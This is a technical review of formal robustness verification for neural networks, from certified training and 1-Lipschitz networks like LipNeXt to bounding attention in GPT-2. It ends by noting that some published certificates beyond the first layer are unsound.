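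Both remedies need much more computation as networks grow. A thousand unstable neurons form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A group of k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns that the joint constraint must cover, and finding the exact constraint for all neurons at once would be as hard as solving the original problem. Verifiers therefore add joint constraints for selected groups and handle the rest by branching, which can double the number of cases with each split. MN-BaB, the verifier that Mao and colleagues used, does this. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that can link several neurons.

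The measured benefits vary widely. Deshmukh and colleagues ran three methods on a small, adversarially trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.08. CROWN verified 62% of 512 images in 0.18 seconds each. Optimising the slopes of its lines raised this to 65%, and a version that can also use split constraints stayed at 65%. On the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, complete verification added 12 points to what CROWN could certify. On the adversarially trained CNN-7 networks, MN-BaB could use both remedies and take up to 1,000 seconds per image, but it verified none of the ten images.

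### Scaling laws for attack-tested accuracy

Attack-tested accuracy limits how high certified accuracy can go, so its growth with scale matters for any forecast of what verifiers could prove. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this growth on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

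L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. If the images are of perfect quality, that limit corresponds to an attack-tested accuracy of about 90%.

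Approaching that limit by scale alone would be impractical. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. This extrapolates a formula from one dataset and one family of networks across nine orders of magnitude of compute, so the 90% figure is more an indication than a forecast. New methods can also exceed the formula's predictions. The current record of 75.28% uses a technique that modifies a network after training.

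The limit may partly reflect the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, a picture of a horse may have changed so much that people no longer agree it shows a horse. A proof of local robustness around the original picture would show that the network still labels the altered one "horse", even where people would not. Certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would therefore be the wrong target, even for a perfect verifier.

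Larger models also resist other kinds of attack better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks altered the images without using the model's internals, for example by overlaying geometric patterns or changing the artistic style. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, and ten times more parameters lowered it by about 13 percentage points. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two trends partly measure the same improvement. None of these attacks has a fixed perturbation radius, so the results can't be compared directly with certified accuracy.

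### Weaknesses of the gap as a measure

A small gap can mean that the network is poor. A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 picture is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. Its attack-tested and certified accuracies are both 10%, so its gap is zero. In a real comparison at 2/255, IBP training gives a gap 30 times smaller than MTL-IBP does, although the MTL-IBP network has higher ordinary, attack-tested and certified accuracy.

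The gap also stops measuring the verifier once certified accuracy reaches zero, because it then equals attack-tested accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' results for EDAC, the gap shrinks from about 72 points at 2/255 to about 42 at 8/255 because the attack succeeded more often at the larger radius, while the verifier proved nothing at either. A score of zero also doesn't show how far a verifier fell short, since it would score zero whether it needed twice its time limit or a billion times as long.

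The gap doesn't account for the verifier's running time. Comparing the gaps of a small and a large network is therefore fair only if the verifier gets a comparable time budget on both, which could mean equal total time or equal time per parameter.

Weak attacks make the gap look larger than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier evaluations had overstated robust accuracy, sometimes by more than 10 points. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, an early version of the largest ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 52.22% against a ten-step attack but 43.78% in the main evaluation.

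This problem is likely to grow with model size, because a strong attack has to run the network many times. The attack that filtered the competition's vision-transformer benchmark could take up to 100,000 runs per image. That is practical for a network with 76,000 parameters, but on a frontier-scale model researchers would have to use far fewer runs and would miss more failures. A wide gap on a very large model could then be due as much to a weak attack as to a weak verifier.

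A narrow gap also doesn't show that a network is robust in a broader sense, because these figures cover only small changes to individual colour values or changes with a small ℓ2 distance. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted an image as safe only if it survived the worst attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

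For very large networks, a ratio of distances would be more informative than a gap between accuracies. The verifier finds the largest radius at which it can prove an image robust, and an attack finds the smallest radius at which it can break the image. If the verifier reaches 0.00001 and the attack succeeds at 0.01, the true limit lies between two values that differ by a factor of 1,000. Tjeng and colleagues made this kind of comparison between guaranteed and true distances on small digit classifiers. Unlike certified accuracy at a fixed radius, the ratio can still show progress when a verifier is far from proving anything at 8/255.

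## Networks trained or built to be easy to certify

Verifiers prove little about the networks that score best against attacks, so some researchers change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training keeps a standard architecture and adds a verifier's bounds to the training loss. A 1-Lipschitz network uses only layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so it needs no separate verifier.

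### The loss in certified training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the correct answer scores badly. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. If "cat" scores 2 higher than "dog" on a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.13.

To make the network robust, training should lower the highest loss anywhere within the perturbation radius. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so researchers use estimates that are too low or too high:

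- Adversarial training uses the worst input that an attack finds. If the attack cuts the lead to 0.5, the loss is 0.47. The true worst case may be higher, because the attack can miss inputs.
- IBP training passes the whole input set through the network as intervals and uses the lower limit on the lead. If that limit is −1, the loss is 1.31. The true worst case can't be higher, but it may be much lower.

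*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines the MTL-IBP loss as α times the IBP loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.56. This loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't affect soundness, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. SABR gets a similar effect by computing intervals only for a small box around the worst input the attack finds.

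Training on IBP intervals from the start is unstable because they are initially so wide. Developers therefore begin with a perturbation radius of zero and raise it gradually, which took hundreds of passes through the data in the original 2018 method. Later work shortened the schedule with better starting weights and an extra penalty term. Kaulen and colleagues found that plain IBP gives better trade-offs when training puts more weight on the ordinary loss, and for longer, than in earlier studies.

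IBP gives looser bounds than CROWN, yet the best certified training methods all rely on it. Training can produce weights for which even IBP's bounds are fairly tight.

### Fewer unstable neurons, lower accuracy

IBP bounds each neuron's input by an interval with midpoint μ and half-width r, and the neuron is unstable if |μ| < r, meaning the interval includes zero. The IBP loss falls when the final intervals get narrower, so training favours weights that keep r small throughout the network, which leaves fewer neurons unstable. Training can also switch neurons off, since a ReLU that is off for the whole input set outputs an interval of zero width.

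The same pressure removes useful features. For example, a neuron can detect edges by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for two neighbouring pixels. Where the pixels are equally bright, μ is zero, so the neuron is unstable at any radius. Subtracting 0.1 inside the ReLU fixes this at ε = 8/255, because the ReLU's input then lies between −0.163 and −0.037 and the neuron is always off. This makes the network easier to verify, but the neuron no longer responds to edges with a contrast below 0.1, and it is unstable for contrasts between 0.037 and 0.163.

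In measurements by Tjeng and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues, certified training left less than a quarter as many neurons unstable as adversarial training did, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 to 22 points at 2/255.

Kaulen and colleagues showed that part of this loss of ordinary accuracy came from poor tuning. They searched 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, and raised that accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by nearly six percentage points over the best published result. At 8/255 they found much less room for improvement.

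### Do wider networks gain certified accuracy?

Larger networks have so far mostly not improved the results of certified training. Ladner and colleagues report a comparison of standard and wide CNN-7 networks in which the wide network had lower certified accuracy at both CIFAR-10 radii. On TinyImageNet, the wide network gained half a point, about as much as CIFAR-10 results can vary between random seeds.

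A likely reason is that IBP's intervals tend to loosen as layers get wider, so keeping them narrow makes a wide network less flexible.

### A certificate from one forward pass

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, with both changes measured here in ℓ2 distance. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so a network made of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz.

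A classifier's Lipschitz limit gives a certified radius directly. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.8, "dog" 0.5 and every other class less, so the margin is 0.3. If the picture moves by a distance δ, the list of scores moves by at most δ. The margin shrinks most when "cat" falls and "dog" rises by δ/√2 each, because the squares of the two changes then add up to δ². The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 × δ. It stays positive while δ is below 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212, so no change smaller than that can alter the answer.

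The picture is certified at a radius of 36/255 (0.141), which needs a margin of 0.2, but not at 72/255 (0.282). For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the margin divided by L√2. The calculation needs only the scores from one forward pass, however large the network is, whereas CROWN needs roughly one forward pass per neuron.

An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz bound if all its layers do, but the bound is usually useless. If each of 20 layers can double distances, the bound for the whole network is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. Dividing the scores by a million would make the network 1-Lipschitz, but it would shrink the margins equally and leave every radius unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary classifier with a 1-Lipschitz one on a single CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary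 classifier had a margin of 10.2 but changed its answer at a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Layers that shrink distances cause the opposite problem, because they shrink the margins too. If each of 20 layers shrank distances by 10%, only about an eighth of the original distance would remain. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and leave all distances unchanged. The loss also has to reward large margins, since a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives certificates that are valid but whose radii are close to zero.

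Constraining each layer need not limit what the network can represent any more than constraining the whole function does. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that suitable 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, though the proofs cover only functions with a single output. A 1-Lipschitz score can also have any decision boundary, for example by measuring the distance to it. A classifier can therefore in principle be 1-Lipschitz without losing accuracy, but the best 1-Lipschitz networks are far less accurate than ordinary ones.

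### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz image classifiers had at most tens of millions of parameters and improved little when made larger. Keeping their weights orthogonal was also slow. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, has up to two billion parameters and makes two main changes.

LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices directly. A normal training step adds a small correction to a matrix, which destroys its orthogonality, so LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which takes a lot of computation. When the step is small, LipNeXt keeps only the first few terms, so an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

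Leaving out terms causes small errors. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, stopping at A²/2 stretches distances by about one part in ten million. After 10,000 such steps, the matrix would stretch distances by 0.1%. A 32-layer LipNeXt multiplies by such matrices 96 times when it processes a picture, so the total stretch could reach about 10% in the worst case. LipNeXt therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

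LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with spatial shifts. A convolution lets neighbouring positions in an image influence each other, but making it preserve distances is hard. LipNeXt instead moves some of the values at each position one step up, down, left or right, and values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. This only reorders the values, so it preserves distances exactly and has no weights to train. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only distance-preserving convolutions among those that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges.

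Certified accuracy depends on how many channels are shifted. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, shifting a quarter of the channels gave a certified accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 67.4% for shifting all of them and 53.6% for shifting none.

Each block adds information about position, rotates the channels, shifts some of them, rotates again and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. Taking absolute values makes the network nonlinear without stretching distances.

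### Accuracy and training cost

Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of two radii. Each pair in the table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. "Extra images" means artificial training pictures from an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% | 5.3 |
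| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% | 17.8 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the times are for a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. At that speed, training the two-billion-parameter network for 300 epochs would take under four days. Training time per epoch doubled when the parameter count doubled, as it would for an ordinary network.

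How much the added parameters raise certified accuracy depends on the radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt beats the earlier result by eight points. At 36/255, BRONet trained with extra images scores slightly higher than the billion-parameter LipNeXt. It scores half a point lower than the larger LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. LipNeXt might also improve with extra images, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this on ImageNet.

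Their clearest scaling experiment uses 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at radius 1. All five networks have 32 layers.

| Width | Parameters, roughly | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

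Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

Larger networks also need enough training data. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images than ImageNet, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting. With extra images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at all three radii they tested. According to Brau and colleagues, another CIFAR-10 study found that doubling the training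 set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

### What a LipNeXt certificate covers

LipNeXt is the clearest case of certification at a billion parameters, but each certificate covers only small ℓ2 changes to one image. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps if all the others stay the same, and a radius of 1 allows it to go from zero to full brightness. Brightening all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by one step is an ℓ2 change of about 1.5, which is outside both radii. The certificates therefore don't cover ordinary changes such as new lighting, a different camera angle or a slightly moved object.

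A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently classifies a picture of a cat as a dog can receive a certificate for "dog". Certified accuracy doesn't count such pictures as successes, but in deployment there are no correct labels to identify the wrong answers.

The network's prediction for an image without a certificate may still be robust, since the margin can shrink more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows. Hu and colleagues don't report LipNeXt's accuracy under attack, so the gap between that and its certified accuracy is unknown.

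Rounding is a further weakness. LipNeXt trains with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz limit then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. This has caused failures in GloRo, an earlier method. Researchers who checked its code built a network that it certified on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found counterexamples within that distance. One common cause of such errors is a procedure that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. Stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

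### The objection from attention

LipNeXt has no attention layers, which language models depend on. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue that Lipschitz limits don't suit language models because the limits compound across layers and prevent attention from switching sharply between words. They also object that the limits apply to distances between vectors, while a language model's real input is text. They base these arguments on earlier studies and did not test them experimentally.

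Attention can greatly amplify a small change in its input. Suppose two words are represented by the numbers x₁ and x₂, and all the layer's learned weights are 1. The layer's output for the first word is then an average of x₁ and x₂, with weights proportional to exp(x₁²) and exp(x₁x₂). With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, both words get equal weight and the output is 5. Raising x₁ to 0.5 gives the second word 99% of the weight and raises the output to 9.9. The output of a 1-Lipschitz layer could change by at most 0.5, compared with 4.9 here.

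At x₁ = 0, the output changes 1/2 + x₂²/4 times as fast as x₁. This factor is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and 2,500.5 for x₂ = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Replacing the products with squared distances between words removes this dependence on input size, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting bound still depends on the length of the text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) designs transformers that are 1-Lipschitz throughout and studies what they can approximate. Even a transformer that could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function would be useful for language only if some 1-Lipschitz function can predict text well with large enough margins.

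How much a change in the input grows across layers depends partly on the network's design. Transformers add each block's output to its input, so even a 1-Lipschitz block can double the distance between two inputs, and 32 such blocks can multiply it by about four billion. Replacing the sum with a weighted average prevents this growth, but only if the blocks stay 1-Lipschitz.

LipNeXt improves steadily with size, which is evidence against the broad claim that Lipschitz limits stop networks from benefiting from scale. This doesn't address the objection about attention, because LipNeXt moves information between neighbouring positions in the same pattern for every image, whereas in attention the pattern depends on the input.

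### Lipschitz-constrained language models

Researchers have tested the objection directly on language models, but only small ones. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. They modified the attention mechanism and capped the weights after every training step. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens (words or parts of words) in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

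| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

A loss of 5.05 means the model with the small bound is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The last model matches the baseline after four times as much training data, but its bound is useless for certification because even a margin of 10 would certify a radius on the order of 10⁻²⁶³.

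The real sensitivity of that model may be far lower. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the baseline's reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues multiplied and added the sensitivity limits of individual components, a simple method that gives a loose bound. They suggest that tighter calculations could help, so a smaller bound might be provable for the same model, but nobody knows whether it would be small enough to be useful.

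Small bounds can work on easier tasks. A two-million-parameter model with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, lower than a published baseline of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues note that this baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

No one has reported a useful language model with a Lipschitz bound small enough for meaningful certificates. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer of any kind certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

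Even with a small bound, a certificate for text is useful only if its radius reaches at least the nearest alternative word, because changing a word replaces one list of numbers with another. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text models that avoids this problem by measuring distance in single edits to the input. It certifies a number of edits in one forward pass.

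## Attempts to verify language models directly

Other researchers leave the transformer unchanged and try to bound what it can compute. One group has bounded the attention in the second of 24 layers of a 355-million-parameter model. Another has bounded separate components of models with up to two billion parameters. Neither has proved anything about the output of a model that large.

### Turning words into sets of numbers

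A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) uses 128 numbers per token, and GPT-2 (124 million parameters) uses 768. Tokens are discrete, so no word lies halfway between "cold" and "frosty". Bound propagation needs a continuous set of inputs, so researchers build one around a sentence in two main ways.

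The simpler input set is a box in which every number in every embedding can change by up to ε, as pixel values do in image verification. For eight tokens in GPT-2, 6,144 values vary at once. The other set comes from a list of alternatives for each word. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of each word's synonyms, and allow every combination across the sentence. With five options for each of 20 words, this set covers about 95 trillion sentences without listing them.

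Both sets also contain points that correspond to no text, so a proof covers more than necessary, and a counterexample may be one of these points rather than actual text.

Another problem is that the box is small compared with the distances between tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens is from its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. (The lead researcher is Zhen Zhang, not the Huan Zhang behind CROWN.) The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. Most of the group's tests on trained models use radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7% of the smallest distance and 1 to 2% of the median.

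A certificate at such a radius covers only someone who can alter the embeddings directly, not someone who replaces one word with another. The distances come from BERT-tiny alone, so the percentages may differ for GPT-2.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas a layer in an image classifier multiplies them by fixed weights. For each token, an attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The score that determines how much one token draws on another is calculated by multiplying each number in the first token's query by the corresponding number in the second token's key, then adding the products. GPT-2 adds 64 products per score, and a change in the input can change both factors in each.

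Shi and colleagues published linear bounds for these products in 2020. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains how the bounds work and where they are loose. Suppose a query number q lies between 0 and 2 and a key number k lies between 1 and 3. Shi and colleagues' upper bound on qk is then 3q, which is valid because k never exceeds 3. Another valid upper bound is q + 2k − 2.

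| q | k | True product | Limit 3q | Limit q + 2k − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Neither limit is tighter everywhere. At the centre of the ranges, both are too high by a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 2 × 2/4 = 1. If loose bounds from earlier layers double both widths, this error quadruples, whereas the error of a ReLU approximation only doubles. Loose bounds therefore increase the error more in an attention layer than in a ReLU layer.

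Using the lower of the two limits at each point would be tighter, but the result would no longer be a single plane, and the number of planes would multiply from step to step. Liu and colleagues write this minimum as the first limit minus ReLU(first limit − second limit), so that a verifier can approximate the ReLU with the adjustable lines that work for ordinary networks. They tested ten transformers, including the compressed language model TinyBERT, on 1,400 sentiment-classification problems, and most bounds were tighter than with the 2020 method. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two other families of adjustable linear bounds for the same products.

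Unlike separate intervals, a zonotope records which uncertain values move together. Suppose q = 1 + α and k = 1 − α, where α lies between −1 and 1. Separate intervals give a range of 0 to 2 for both q and k, and 0 to 4 for their product. Multiplying the expressions gives 1 − α², which lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary zonotope has to approximate the α² term, while a polynomial zonotope keeps it.

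Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes because exact verification is often infeasible. According to Zhang and colleagues, polynomial zonotopes were applied in 2025 to purpose-built classifiers with at most ten transformer blocks and far fewer than a million parameters. The group that built the verifier for those classifiers later excluded BERT-sized models from its work as intractable.

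The obstacle is the number of terms. Multiplying two expressions with h terms each can produce h² terms, or about 590,000 for a single GPT-2 score. Even with bounds that take less computation, verification is much slower than running the model. *Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that verification takes seconds, while running the model takes milliseconds.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

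The head then uses the softmax function to turn its scores into weights that add up to 1. Each token's weight is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. If there are two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1, the weight of the first can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. With scores between −3 and 3, the range is 0.002 to 0.998, so the bounds barely constrain where the head attends.

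A verifier can tighten these bounds because the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose it finds that token A's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, B's between 0.2 and 0.5, and C's between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow A and B to tie at 0.5. But A and C together take up at least 0.6, so B can't exceed 0.4, and A always gets the most attention.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes exact bounds on the output of the softmax step when only the score intervals are known. To find the lowest possible output, the method sorts the tokens by how much each would add to it, from least to most. The minimum occurs when the tokens up to some point in this order have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. For 128 tokens, this leaves 129 combinations to check instead of 2¹²⁸. The paper also proves that no method can give tighter bounds from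 the score intervals alone.

The improvement is large on easy problems. For a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches as tokens and ε = 0.03, the certified share of correctly classified test images rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

In their test on artificial problems, the share certified fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to zero with 32 or more, even with an exact softmax bound. Most of this decline probably reflects smaller true margins rather than looser bounds. The average margin that remained after an attack fell from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the gap between this margin and the proved bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

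*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the computational hardness of verifying attention comes from the query-key product, not from softmax, which Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi regard as the reason transformers are hard to verify. A program can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard if the query can vary too, even for two tokens that each vary within a box. The problem for one head also has an exact, efficient solution when each token has a finite list of substitutes, so discrete words are not the source of the hardness either. This solution doesn't extend easily to later layers, where each token's vector depends on all the words in the sentence and no longer comes from a short list.

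Ataei also bounds whole heads at once instead of one operation at a time. On GPT-2, the resulting certificate was tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These tests changed each head's inputs directly, so they left out any slack from earlier layers. The certificate's error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the output's range shrinks in proportion to the radius. Halving the radius therefore roughly halves the relative error, so results at very small radii are a poor guide to radii large enough to cover a changed word.

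Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides the results by the numbers' standard deviation. This division can make the bounds very wide when the lower bound on the standard deviation is near zero. If the standard deviation could be as low as 0.01, for example, a centred value of 0.5 could become 50. Zhang and colleagues report that plain interval bounds through BERT-tiny's normalisation reached widths of around 10¹⁵.

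They avoid this by using the cap that normalisation puts on each number's size. The normalised numbers average 0 and their squares average at most 1, so if there are d of them, none can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For GPT-2's 768 numbers, the cap is about 27.7 before the layer's learned rescaling. The cap stops the bounds from exploding, but it is the same for every input, so a bound that reaches it contains no information about the sentence.

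The competition's small vision transformers avoid part of this difficulty, because their designers replaced the normalisation component.

### How the GPT-2 certificates work

Zhang and colleagues mainly certify where a head attends rather than what the model outputs. For a given token, they try to prove that the same position receives the most attention throughout the box. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they only need to show that the top score stays highest. In the first layer, they express the difference between the top score and each other score as a polynomial in the input changes and bound it directly.

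For later layers, passing polynomial zonotopes through one layer after another produces too many terms, and merging terms loosens the bounds. The researchers therefore approximate everything before the target layer in a single step:

1. They compute how fast each number entering the target layer changes with each number in the embeddings, at the original input.
2. They treat the earlier layers as a linear function with these slopes.
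3. They keep the input directions with the largest effects (128 of 6,144 for GPT-2) and merge the others into one error term per token.
4. They enlarge this error term to allow for curvature, because the earlier layers are not really linear.

The third step makes the bounds looser but keeps them sound. The fourth depends on how much the slopes can change inside the box, and nobody can compute a tight upper bound on that change for a transformer. So the researchers measure the slopes at 30 sampled points, take the largest change and multiply it by a safety factor.

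To certify GPT-2's next token, they apply the same method to the 20 most likely tokens. For the other 50,237, they use a cruder test that bounds each token's score using how far the model's final internal vector can move. They again estimate this distance from samples, this time 20, and multiply it by a safety factor of 2.

### Certified rates from 1,218 to 355 million parameters

The certified rates in the table count every case in which the method reports a guarantee. The attack combines random sampling with a gradient-based search.

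| Model and parameters | Property | Radius | Certified | Attack-tested | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,218 | First-layer attention | 0.02 | 85.0% | 85.0% | under 0.1 |
| BERT-tiny, 4.4 million | Second-layer attention | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| BERT-tiny, 4.4 million | Sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | First-layer attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 |
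| GPT-2, 124 million | Second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 or 220 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Next token | 0.001 | 92.0% | 96.0% | about 22 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Next token | 0.002 | 40.0% | 90.0% | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | Second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 2,700 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | Second-layer attention | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | not reported |

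The figures of 41.1% and 90.9% for GPT-2 medium come from three inputs of eight tokens each. For every input, the researchers tested all 16 heads in the second layer at all eight positions, which gives 384 cases in total. The method certified that the most-attended position would not change in 158 cases (41.1%), and the attack failed to change it in 349 (90.9%). The 2,700 seconds is the time for the 128 cases of one input. The tests did not cover the other 22 layers or the text that the model would produce.

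The gap between the two rates widens with size and depth. In GPT-2's second layer, the gap is 30 points. In the third layer, where the researchers tested a single input, the rates were 27.1% and 62.5%. They attribute the wider gaps mainly to the input directions they merge. GPT-2 medium has 8,192 directions, and they still keep only 128. Keeping more would take more computation, and they haven't tested how much it would help at that size.

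The running times are uncertain. The main results give 22 seconds per input for GPT-2's second layer, but the detailed account gives about 130 seconds for the linear approximation and 90 for the attention bounds. Moving from GPT-2 to GPT-2 medium therefore increased the time 120-fold by the first figure or 12-fold by the second set, a difference that matters a great deal for extending the method to larger models.

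CROWN did worse than plain interval bounds on GPT-2's second layer, certifying 0.2% of cases compared with 26.9%. CROWN bounds each of the 64 products in a score separately and adds up the errors. The interval method in this test bounds the whole sum at once, so products with opposite signs cancel. CROWN did better on the synthetic model, which has only four products per score.

The next-token results look strong at a radius of 0.001 but fall to 40% at 0.002. The study's main results list 90% at 0.002, but that figure covers only the 20 most likely tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers also inferred it by assuming that every case that survived the attack would pass the test on those tokens.

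Certificates for attention can be useful to people who study how models work. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts at a radius of 0.0005. They certified the most-attended position in every prompt for one head but in only one prompt for the other. Much of this difference is probably real, rather than a result of the second head being harder to bound, because certified and attack-tested rates are within three points of each other across the first layer as a whole.

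### Certificates that proved false

The results that Zhang and colleagues report beyond the first layer are not sound, although they describe all their certificates as sound. These results rely on a maximum over 30 sampled points, which can be lower than the true maximum because 30 points leave almost all of a 6,144-dimensional space unexplored.

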